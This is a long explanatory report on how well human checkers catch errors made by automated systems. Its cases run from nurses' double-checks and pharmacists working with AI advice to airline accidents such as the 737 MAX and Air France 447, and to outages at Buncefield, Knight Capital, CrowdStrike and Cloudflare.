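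Hospital staff override other safeguards besides pop-up warnings. In *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*, Grissinger counted 583 error reports in Pennsylvania from 2013 and 2014 that mentioned an override. About 77 percent involved dispensing cabinets, which let a nurse take out a drug before a pharmacist has approved the order. Only 8 percent involved the systems doctors use to order medicines. Because these are counts of reported errors, they don't measure how often staff override each safeguard.

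### Too little time

When nurses skip a double check, they often do so knowingly. Across the studies in Koyama's review, they carried out the required double checks for between about half and nearly all doses. In a more recent study cited by Zhao and colleagues, nurses said that when time was short, they skipped the check if they considered the drug low-risk or trusted themselves and their colleagues. That may be a sensible way to ration attention, but it fails when many doses share a fault, such as a mislabelled batch, because the drug looks routine and the nurse's skill doesn't prevent the error.

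In an emergency, nurses may double-check medicines without catching any errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports on staged emergencies in which hospital teams treated a child who needed urgent drugs. The teams made 29 errors in ordering or preparing medicines that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the step that was wrong but did not recognise the error. With so few errors, the true catch rate could still be as high as one in ten. The researchers did not run the same task at a relaxed pace, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from haste rather than the difficulty of the calculations.

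Time of day also appears to matter. In a Dutch study that Eze and colleagues include, nurses did not follow the barcode-scanning procedure for 63 percent of nearly 5,800 doses. The odds of this were 3.6 times as high between six and ten in the evening as in the early morning. The evening nurses may have been more tired, had more patients each, or been trying not to wake people.

Reducing interruptions may help. On three wards in another Dutch hospital, nurses began wearing a tabard during drug rounds to tell others not to disturb them. Interruptions fell by 75 percent and errors by 66 percent. The study had no comparison ward, and nurses may also have taken more care because they were wearing a bright tabard and a researcher was nearby. Still, a tabard costs much less than a second nurse, who has to stop other work each time a colleague calls for a check. In a survey by Schwappach and colleagues,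 a third of the nurses said these calls often distracted them.

### Leaving it to the other person

In that survey of 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals, 95 percent found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they prepared. Fifteen percent admitted that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, and 30 percent said that some of their colleagues did. People tend to notice this fault more readily in others than in themselves, so the true share may be closer to 30 percent.

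Ninety-four percent of the nurses were convinced that their unit's way of double checking was beneficial, and 83 percent were confident that they detected every important inconsistency. Yet 45 percent agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a check, and 28 percent called the check a superficial routine. The nurses' confidence seems too high, given that the pairs in Lausanne missed around 40 percent of the planted errors, although those pairs were different staff doing a different task.

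Sagan's reasoning implies that a nurse takes more care without a second checker. A hospital study by O'Connell and colleagues, cited by Schwappach and colleagues, comes close to testing this. Nurses at the hospital strongly opposed a move from double to single checking, but eighteen months after the change they welcomed it and said they felt more confident and more accountable for the medicines they gave. The survey measured how the nurses felt, and a nurse can feel more accountable without catching more errors. The older comparison of double and single checks favors double checking, since errors were about 40 percent more common with one nurse than with two.

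Seniority makes the sharing uneven. Koyama's review found that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation.

### Can better design raise the catch rate?

Many of these failures come from how the work is arranged, so defenders of human checks argue that hospitals should fix the arrangement before they give up on human checkers. Eze and colleagues pooled 14 studies of measures nurses had used to reduce medication administration errors. On average, the measures cut the odds of an error by about 30 percent, and "smart" technology built into the nurses' workflow worked best. Results varied enormously between studies, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital could expect.

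One of those studies shows how a tool can help checkers. An American emergency department gave its nurses a calculator for heparin, a blood thinner whose dose is easy to get wrong, and also required an independent double check. Staff made errors in 14 percent of cases when they used the calculator and in 23 percent when they did not. The nurses who skipped the calculator may have been busier, which would exaggerate its benefit.

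In the Michigan study, showing pharmacists the model's uncertainty raised the overall catch rate from 90.5 to 95 percent. It also made them faster than they were with plain advice. When the model wrongly flagged a correct vial, they took an average of 7.6 seconds to decide with the uncertainty shown and 9.3 seconds without it.

But a checker can always catch more misfills by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates the ability to tell wrong items from right ones from the readiness to object. Its usual measure of the ability is:

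*d*′ = *z*(share of misfills rejected) − *z*(share of correct vials rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. From the percentages in the table above, *d*′ is about 2.5 for pharmacists working alone, 3.0 with plain advice and 3.1 with the uncertainty shown. The advice made them noticeably better at telling wrong vials from right ones. The uncertainty chart improved this very little and mainly made them more willing to reject vials. Lester and colleagues also suggest that the chart made the pharmacists doubtful and more cautious.

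The extra caution may be worthwhile, since a second look takes seconds and a wrong drug can put someone in hospital. The number of correct vials sent back for each extra misfill stopped depends on how rare misfills are. In a pharmacy where 25 of every 10,000 vials were wrong, the same percentages would mean about one more misfill stopped with the chart and about 300 more correct vials sent back. If each took a minute to check again, that would be five hours' work, and pharmacists who kept finding nothing wrong might become less cautious.

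Another possibility is to change when the advice appears. If the pharmacist decides first and sees the model's answer only when it differs from hers, she has to make her own judgement instead of simply adopting the model's, so the pharmacy gets two. Earlier experiments had mixed results. In one, doctors made more accurate diagnoses when the advice came after their own first decision. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice beforehand, and rarely changed their minds when it came later.

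Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, tested both arrangements with 50 American pharmacists and the same kind of mock vials. Each pharmacist checked 100 vials with advice on the screen from the start, 100 with advice shown only after they disagreed with the model, and 100 with no advice. After each vial in the two conditions with advice, they rated their trust in the model from 0 to 100. When the model flagged a correct vial as wrong, trust fell by about 18 points if the advice appeared after the pharmacist's decision and by 16 if it had been visible from the start. This small gap suggests that people resent a false alarm more when it comes after they have made a correct decision.

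The paper analyses only these trust ratings and leaves out the block without advice. It does not report how many misfills the pharmacists caught in each arrangement, and its counts of the different kinds of vial don't match the design it describes, so readers cannot calculate a catch rate. Lower trust could make pharmacists check more carefully, or ignore the model when it is right.

The model's accuracy was again only about 79 percent. Wrong advice lowered trust by about 16 points and correct advice raised it by about 3, so roughly five correct answers made up for one mistake. At 79 percent accuracy, the pharmacists got fewer than four correct answers for each mistake, but at the model's normal 98.5 percent they would get about 65. In daily use, they would probably come to trust the model much more than they did in the experiment, and would almost stop expecting the rare misfill that it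 approved.

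## What do aviation accidents show about pilots as a check on automation?

Airline pilots should be unusually good at checking automation. They practise for failures in simulators, two of them watch the same instruments, and their own lives are at risk if they miss a problem. When they fail, flight recorders usually show what the aircraft did and how the crew responded, often to the second.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

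Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and its tests suggested that with them the aircraft would not handle as the rules required when its nose was high. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which moves the horizontal tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) becomes too steep. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing also needed MCAS to make the aircraft feel enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

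In October 2018 an engineer in Bali replaced the left sensor on one of Lion Air's 737 MAX aircraft. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, which the installation test should have revealed. The engineer told investigators that the sensor had passed, but the photographs the engineer supplied were of another aircraft.

The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening. As it took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and kept shaking for the whole flight. The captain gave control to the first officer, compared the instruments and decided that his own were wrong. When the nose kept dropping, an off-duty pilot in the spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain switched off the motor that moved the tail, tried it again, saw the nose drop, and switched it back off. He left it off, and the crew flew the rest of the way by hand.

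These pilots caught the fault but did not get it repaired. The captain's written report listed three warnings but left out the shaking column and the switches, because he had not understood how the symptoms were connected. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines, tested the system and released the aircraft. Similarly, a pharmacy can leave the cause of an error in place if it replaces one wrong bag without looking in the slot.

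The next morning, October 29, the same aircraft left Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610 with 189 people on board, and the warnings began again at take-off. Once the crew had raised the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose. The captain raised it with a switch on the control wheel, and a few seconds after he released the switch, MCAS lowered it again. The flight recorder logged this cycle 21 times in just over five minutes. Meanwhile the first officer was looking through the handbook for a checklist on unreliable airspeed, and air traffic controllers kept giving the crew new headings. Then the captain handed over control without mentioning how often he had been correcting the nose. The first officer pressed the switch only briefly each time, and about a minute later the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

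### What the pilots had to go on

Neither crew knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the manuals and the training. They also had no warning that the two angle sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant this warning to be standard, but a software mistake made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing found the mistake, decided it did not affect safety, and left the fix for the next update of the display software. The pilots therefore saw warnings about airspeed, altitude and control feel, all caused by the bad sensor, but none that identified the sensor.

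Boeing assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds if MCAS activated wrongly. It classed the failure as "major" rather than "hazardous", so the rules did not require a detailed analysis of what could cause it. Its simulator tests moved the tail by 0.6 degrees, although MCAS could move it by 2.5 degrees at low speed. The tests also left out a false sensor reading, which would have set off other alarms. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one because the pilot would cancel each in turn.

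On flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, but he took ten seconds to use the switch that moved the tail back, and eight seconds the next time. He noticed that something was wrong as quickly as Boeing had assumed a pilot would, but he was slower than Boeing had assumed to use the switch, which was the action that mattered. Nobody had taught him to connect that action with these symptoms.

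Boeing had in effect assumed that pilots would catch the fault nearly 100 percent of the time, without testing them on it. Pilots can stop a fault only if they recognise it and know how to respond, so leaving out the warning and the training removed much of the check they provided, even though both pilots were still in the cockpit.

The crew on the evening flight managed without either, but their captain had discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer before take-off, and they had a third pilot to help. On flight 610, the voice recorder picked up no discussion of the aircraft's recent faults before departure. KNKT also found that flight 610's first officer did not know the airspeed checklist well and that his training records showed repeated trouble handling the aircraft. Better pilots might have saved the flight, but airlines have to plan for pilots of ordinary ability.

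### The same design in every aircraft

Investigators suspected the sensor within days. On November 7 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered crews to use a revised procedure if the tail moved by itself. While Boeing worked on the software, the aircraft kept flying with MCAS unchanged, so safety depended on the pilots.

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another bad angle reading had triggered MCAS. This time, Boeing had warned every operator about MCAS four months earlier, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS alone. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* reports the NTSB's view that the crew's response, their handling of the engines and the airline's training also contributed. Even on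 that view, a written warning had not been enough to make the pilots a dependable check.

The sensors on the two aircraft failed for unrelated reasons. A repair shop had miscalibrated the first, and the NTSB thinks a bird probably knocked the vane off the second. Each sensor failure was isolated, but every 737 MAX shared a design that turned any such failure into the same emergency. This design fault had no effect on most flights, so the fleet's record of safe flights provided little evidence about it.

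US regulators grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months. The FAA's (2020) review of the changes explained that MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle is steep, and always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose. Pilots remained a check on the automation, and Boeing gave them new procedures and training. But the FAA required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the tail controls.

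### Two faults on the Airbus A330

On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the Airbus A330's three flight-data units began to produce false values. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the official Australian report, found that two minutes later the flight-control computers responded to false angle readings by pitching the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. A second, milder dive followed nearly three minutes later. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, Western Australia, about an hour after the dives.

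No pilot could have stopped the first dive in time, but the Qantas pilots recovered well and limited the consequences. That is valuable but different from checking an action before it takes effect. They also had no reason to expect the fault. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm, which protected every crew.

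On June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot switched off, and the flight controls went into a mode with fewer automatic protections. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators' finding that "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the aircraft.

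Neither co-pilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and the aircraft left its safe range of flight in under a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the co-pilots did not recover the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither had been trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude or to fly it with doubtful airspeed readings. The investigators described the crew as "completely surprised", according to the magazine Flying.

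The two A330 crews faced different tasks. On the Qantas flight, the computers issued a wrong command that ended within two seconds, and the pilots could still fly the aircraft. On Air France 447, the computers correctly detected that the speed readings were unreliable and handed control to the pilots, who had to fly without them. A sudden handover tests a crew more severely than a brief fault does, because it demands the most of pilots who have had little to do.

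In 2023, a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the crash of flight AF447, but in May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airbus said in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to France's highest court. If the conviction stands, a company that relies on a person to take over from its machine could be held responsible for whether that person was equipped to do so.

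### Überlingen: the controller and the collision warning

The pilots in these accidents did too little or acted too late. Over Überlingen, in southern Germany, a person's intervention helped cause a collision that an automatic system was about to prevent.

Late on July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet bound for Brussels were approaching each other at the same altitude. Both carried collision-warning systems, which communicate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. But just before the systems gave these instructions, the air traffic controller noticed the danger and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

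Its pilots began to descend within seven seconds, according to the aviation journalist David Learmount. Their collision-warning system then told them to climb. One of them pointed this out, but another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the order, which may have persuaded them to keep descending. The 757's crew also descended, as their own system told them to. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing 71 people, according to the official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

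If the controller had said nothing, the Tupolev's crew would probably have followed the system's instruction to climb, and the aircraft would have missed each other. The controller did not know what the systems had advised. He was also alone, because his employer had for years let one of the two night controllers rest when traffic was light, according to the official findings listed by the Aviation Safety Network. A second controller might have seen the conflict sooner, when an order to descend would still have been safe.

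The same findings describe the rules on collision warnings as incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's crew had two independent sources of advice, no clear rule for choosing between them and only seconds to decide. They wrongly trusted the controller over the collision warning, while the nurse who gave diltiazem to a patient with seizures made the opposite mistake by trusting the machine over the handwritten chart. No general rule in favour of people or machines would have prevented both errors, but a specific rule can work. Pilots now learn to follow the collision warning even when a controller tells them otherwise.

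### The long-run accident record

Accident reports leave out flights on which automation worked or pilots corrected it. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers Western-built passenger and cargo jets, and a few others, from 1958 to 2025. It divides them into four generations by cockpit technology.

| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights, ten-year average | Period ending |
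|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials, early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | More capable autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computer-controlled flight with automatic limits | 0.04 | 2025 |

The newest generation of aircraft has about one-sixtieth the accident rate of the first. But the figures come from different decades, and airports, weather forecasts, engines and air traffic control also changed over that time. Airbus credits regulation, training and a stronger safety culture with part of the improvement. From the 1980s, for example, airlines began routinely training crews to share information and question one another.

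Comparing the last two generations of aircraft over the same ten years avoids some of this difficulty. Generation 4 had between a quarter and a third as many fatal accidents per flight as generation 3. But generation 4 aircraft are newer, and may more often fly for airlines with good maintenance and training.

The result also depends on how Airbus sorts aircraft and accidents. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 but counts as generation 3 because it lacks the computer-controlled flight system that defines generation 4. If each generation made roughly 150 million flights in those ten years, moving the two MAX crashes into generation 4 would change the rates from 0.14 and 0.04 to about 0.13 and 0.05. Generation 4 would still be safer, but by a factor of two to three. Airbus also leaves out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established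 the cause. Including it would raise generation 4's rate by less than 0.01. Airbus has an interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79 percent of generation 4's flights in 2025.

The figures for particular kinds of accident are better evidence that technology helped. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that the rate of fatal crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground was 87 percent lower in generation 3 than in generation 2. Generation 3 introduced navigation displays and terrain warnings, which address that problem. The rate of fatal accidents from loss of control fell by 91 percent between generations 3 and 4, as computers began to stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. A general improvement in airlines would not obviously have reduced these accidents so sharply.

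Much of this technology checks the pilots. Terrain warnings alert pilots who are about to hit a mountain, and automatic limits stop them from pulling the nose up too far. The record is therefore much more direct evidence for adding machine checks to human work than for removing human checks from automated work. Every flight in the table also had human pilots, so the low rate of 0.04 reflects the aircraft and crew together, and nobody knows what the rate would be without the crew.

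### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Air France 447 fits an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. These tend to be the hardest tasks, such as handling situations the designer did not foresee. The operator also has to take over when the machine fails, probably in unusual conditions and with little recent practice.

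Bainbridge also saw problems with relying on an operator to watch for failures. Research on attention had shown that even motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. The operator must also judge whether the machine is working correctly, even though the designer chose it because it makes those decisions better or faster than a person can. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

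Stephen Casner and colleagues tested her claim about lost practice directly in a study published in 2014, in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

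Pilots' hand-flying skills can also deteriorate. In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach in a simulator without the usual automatic help. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Bainbridge's argument predicts this difference, though age and aircraft type might explain some of it.

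Surprise adds to the problem. In an earlier experiment by Casner and colleagues, 18 airline pilots dealt with stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a simulator. They responded well when an event came in the form familiar from their training, but less reliably when it came unexpectedly. A pilot who passes a rehearsed test may therefore do much worse when an emergency arises on a routine flight.

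These experiments support Bainbridge, but pilots seem to lose the ability to work out what is happening sooner than they lose the ability to steer. The crews of Air France 447 and Lion Air 610 most needed to work out what was happening. Teaching pilots to do this probably requires practice with instrument failures they have not been told about, as well as extra hours of hand-flying in good weather.

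Automation can make pilots worse at handling emergencies without making flying more dangerous, because it can also reduce the number of emergencies by enough to compensate. The same applies to the better pharmacy robot with a less attentive checker. Bainbridge's argument is therefore compatible with the accident record, but it is a reason not to assume that pilots will catch whatever the automation gets wrong.

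### One pilot instead of two

Some in the industry have proposed removing one of the two pilots from the cockpit for part or all of a flight. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, the airliner would carry only one pilot.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began researching both ideas in 2021. Dutch and German aerospace researchers assessed the risks for the agency, and their work ended with the *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). The project concluded that with present cockpits, safety equal to that of a two-pilot crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". EASA then paused the work, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). Large airliners therefore still need two pilots.

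AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that, before EASA reconsiders the rules, it wants cockpits that can manage a lone pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups. The pilots' federation IFALPA doubts that such systems could ever make up for the missing pilot. The risks it listed in a paper for the assembly of the UN's aviation agency included fatigue, incapacitation and mistakes that nobody else is there to correct. Its members' jobs depend on the decision, but EASA's own researchers had identified the same risks.

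The accidents partly support both sides. An extra person noticed the dive on the evening flight to Jakarta, but neither of the two pilots in the cockpit of Air France 447 recognised the stall. The emergencies on Air France 447 and Qantas 72 both began during the cruise, when the first of the two proposals would leave one pilot alone.

The lack of proof that one pilot is as safe as two does not show that one is less safe, but airlines could hardly settle the question by trial. To show with 95 percent confidence that the fatal accident rate was no higher than the 0.04 per million flights of generation 4 jets, they would need about 75 million single-pilot flights without a fatal accident. All the generation 4 jets in the world, flying as often as they did in 2025, would take about three and a half years to make that many flights. Regulators will have to rely mainly on simulators and engineering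 analysis, which failed to reveal the danger of MCAS before the 737 MAX entered service.

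## How have faults spread through industrial plants, markets and computer networks?

The speed of a fault helps to show whether an attentive person could have stopped it. When MCAS pushed down the nose of a 737 MAX, the pilots had seconds to respond. Control-room staff at an English fuel depot had two and a half hours to notice that a tank was about to overflow, but they missed it. In share trading and computer networks, a fault can do much of its damage before anyone has read the first warning.

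### Buncefield: two and a half hours to notice

The Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire stored fuel for London and south-east England. On the evening of Saturday, December 10, 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge sent the fuel level to a screen in the control room. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the reading stopped rising while the tank kept filling. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and just after 6:01 the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people and started a fire that burned for five days, according to *Buncefield*, the 2011 official account by the British regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door would have been much busier on a weekday.

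The control room had three alarms for a high level, and all of them depended on the gauge. None sounded, because the gauge had stuck below the levels that triggered them. The supervisors controlled filling by waiting for alarms, so they took the silence to mean that the tank still had room.

A separate switch near the top of the tank should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded its own alarm. It was designed as a check independent of the gauge. The switch had a test lever, and after each test somebody had to padlock the lever in the right position, because the switch stopped working if the lever dropped. The supplier had not explained this. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off, so a routine test could leave the switch disabled.

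The pipeline fed the tank at 550,000 litres an hour until shortly before the explosion. About 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, went in between 3:05 and 5:37. A supervisor who compared the readings at 3:30 and 4:30 would have seen no change, although 550,000 litres had entered the tank in that hour.

The control room made this comparison difficult. Its one screen could fully display only one tank at a time, and Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. Another site controlled the pipeline, and the supervisors could not see whether petrol was flowing or how fast. A steady reading could also be normal, because road tankers sometimes drew fuel from a tank while a pipeline filled it. The supervisors also seem to have been confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank.

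The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. They did not always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours a week, and the depot handled four times as much fuel as it had in the late 1960s. They had brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind them when a tank was nearly full. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable.

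Supervisors at Buncefield were still formally responsible for checking the tank's level, but they had come to rely on alarms that failed whenever the gauge did. Later versions of the gauge software could sound an alarm when a reading didn't fit the filling data, which would have given the supervisors most of the two and a half hours to act. They would still have had to telephone another terminal or send someone to an alarm point on the neighbouring site, because nobody had ever connected the red "stop" button on their screen. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that protection against overfilling should be separate from normal monitoring and should not depend on operators responding to alarms.

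Tanker drivers and members of the public eventually saw the vapour cloud and alerted the staff, and somebody pressed the fire alarm. The alarm started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by then.

Buncefield shows that having plenty of time does not help people catch a false reading if they have nothing to compare it with. It is not an example of a fault repeating across many items, because the one stuck gauge affected only one tank.

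### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a software fault made it buy and sell billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had ordered, and it lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, traced the fault back nine years (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

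Knight's router received customers' orders and, where necessary, split them into smaller ones to send to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg kept sending these smaller orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software, which left Power Peg with nothing to make it stop, and did not retest the function.

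In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The code reused the setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg from all eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody else checked the work.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, and the eighth started Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, an average of nearly 19,000 trades per order, or about 1,500 trades a second.

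From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails gave Knight a chance to find the fault before trading began, but it had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened either.

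Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as trading began. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or sound an alarm, could not block orders, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning. If these positions grew at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

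No person could have reacted that quickly, but 45 minutes was long enough to disconnect the router. Knight had no procedure for when to do so, and staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, because further orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. Blaming the new code was reasonable, since it was the most recent change, but the fault lay in the one server that had not received it.

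The SEC thought that a simple double check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. Knight had never required this human check, which staff could have done at an ordinary working pace before the market opened. Comparing eight servers is also much easier than judging whether a trade makes sense. Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but that could not expose the fault because the orders that triggered it only began on August 1.

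Automatic controls could have limited the damage even with the wrong code in place. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those coming in, although another part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete. It also had no limit on the firm's total exposure that would have blocked further orders. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders.

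Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described it as the first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to the markets.

### CrowdStrike: one file sent to everyone

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, and it regularly sends customers' computers small files that describe new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it released a file that made Windows crash, then withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the fault had reached about 8.5 million devices, an average of roughly 1,800 a second. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported that this was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but that many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

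Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not restart the ones that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. It took until July 29 for about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to the definition for this kind of file, which listed 21 pieces of information when the program on the customer's computer supplied only 20. The mismatch had no effect for more than four months because the tests and earlier files accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program never had to read it. One of the additions on July 19 required a particular value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

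An automatic validator had passed the file. The validator also worked from the definition with 21 entries, so, like the nurse's barcode scan at UCSF, it had the same mistake it needed to find. CrowdStrike had released the file partly because it trusted the validator and partly because four earlier additions of the same type had worked. None of those four had used the 21st entry, so their success was no evidence about it.

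A person reading the file would probably have missed the fault too, because spotting it required knowing that the program supplied only 20 entries, which CrowdStrike's engineers had overlooked. Loading the file onto a single Windows computer would have been a much better check, since the computer would soon have crashed. CrowdStrike had run a test like this on the first file of each type but not on every later one, and it now tests them all.

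CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages. It tried them on its own computers, then gave them to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It sent the attack files to everyone at once because they were meant to counter new threats quickly. If it had first sent the July file to 1 percent of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, and waited, only about 85,000 would have crashed. Nobody had removed a check from this process. CrowdStrike had never planned a trial of each file, by a person or a machine, because it considered the validator sufficient.

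### Cloudflare: a new file every five minutes

Cloudflare carries traffic for websites and blocks attacks on them. Its software scores how likely each visitor is to be a bot, using a file that another program regenerates every five minutes and sends to every machine on the network. On November 18, 2025, this file brought down much of the network.

Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day that the trouble started with a change to a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change added duplicate entries to the file, which normally had about 60, and took it over the traffic software's limit of 200. The software crashed instead of rejecting the file and keeping the previous one. The limit that turned the bad file into an outage was itself a safeguard, which Cloudflare had set to control how much memory the software used.

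The first errors reached customers at 11:28. An automated test detected them at 11:31, and staff began investigating at 11:32. But they weren't confident that the file was responsible until 13:37, and didn't stop new copies going out until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

The fault was harder to diagnose because the database permission change was made gradually. The change had reached only part of the database, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, which seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, hosted by another company, went down by coincidence.

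Some Cloudflare customers were on an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away real people. If all customers had been on that version, the websites would have stayed up and the fault might have taken longer to notice.

On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare had another outage after making an urgent change to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in a popular web programming tool. The outage affected 28 percent of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) traces both outages to the same gap. New software went to employees first and then to a growing share of customers, but new settings reached the whole network within seconds. CrowdStrike had described almost the same gap in its own procedures 16 months before the November outage.

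Cloudflare has since begun releasing settings gradually and reversing them automatically if something goes wrong. Its software now keeps using the last working file when it can't read a new one. The company expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic.

The process had never included a human check of the file, and one would hardly have been practical. The program produced 288 files a day, nearly all harmless, and a reviewer would have had five minutes for each. The database change happened only once, so somebody could have reviewed it, but the reviewer would have needed to know that an unrelated program depended on the database never returning duplicates.

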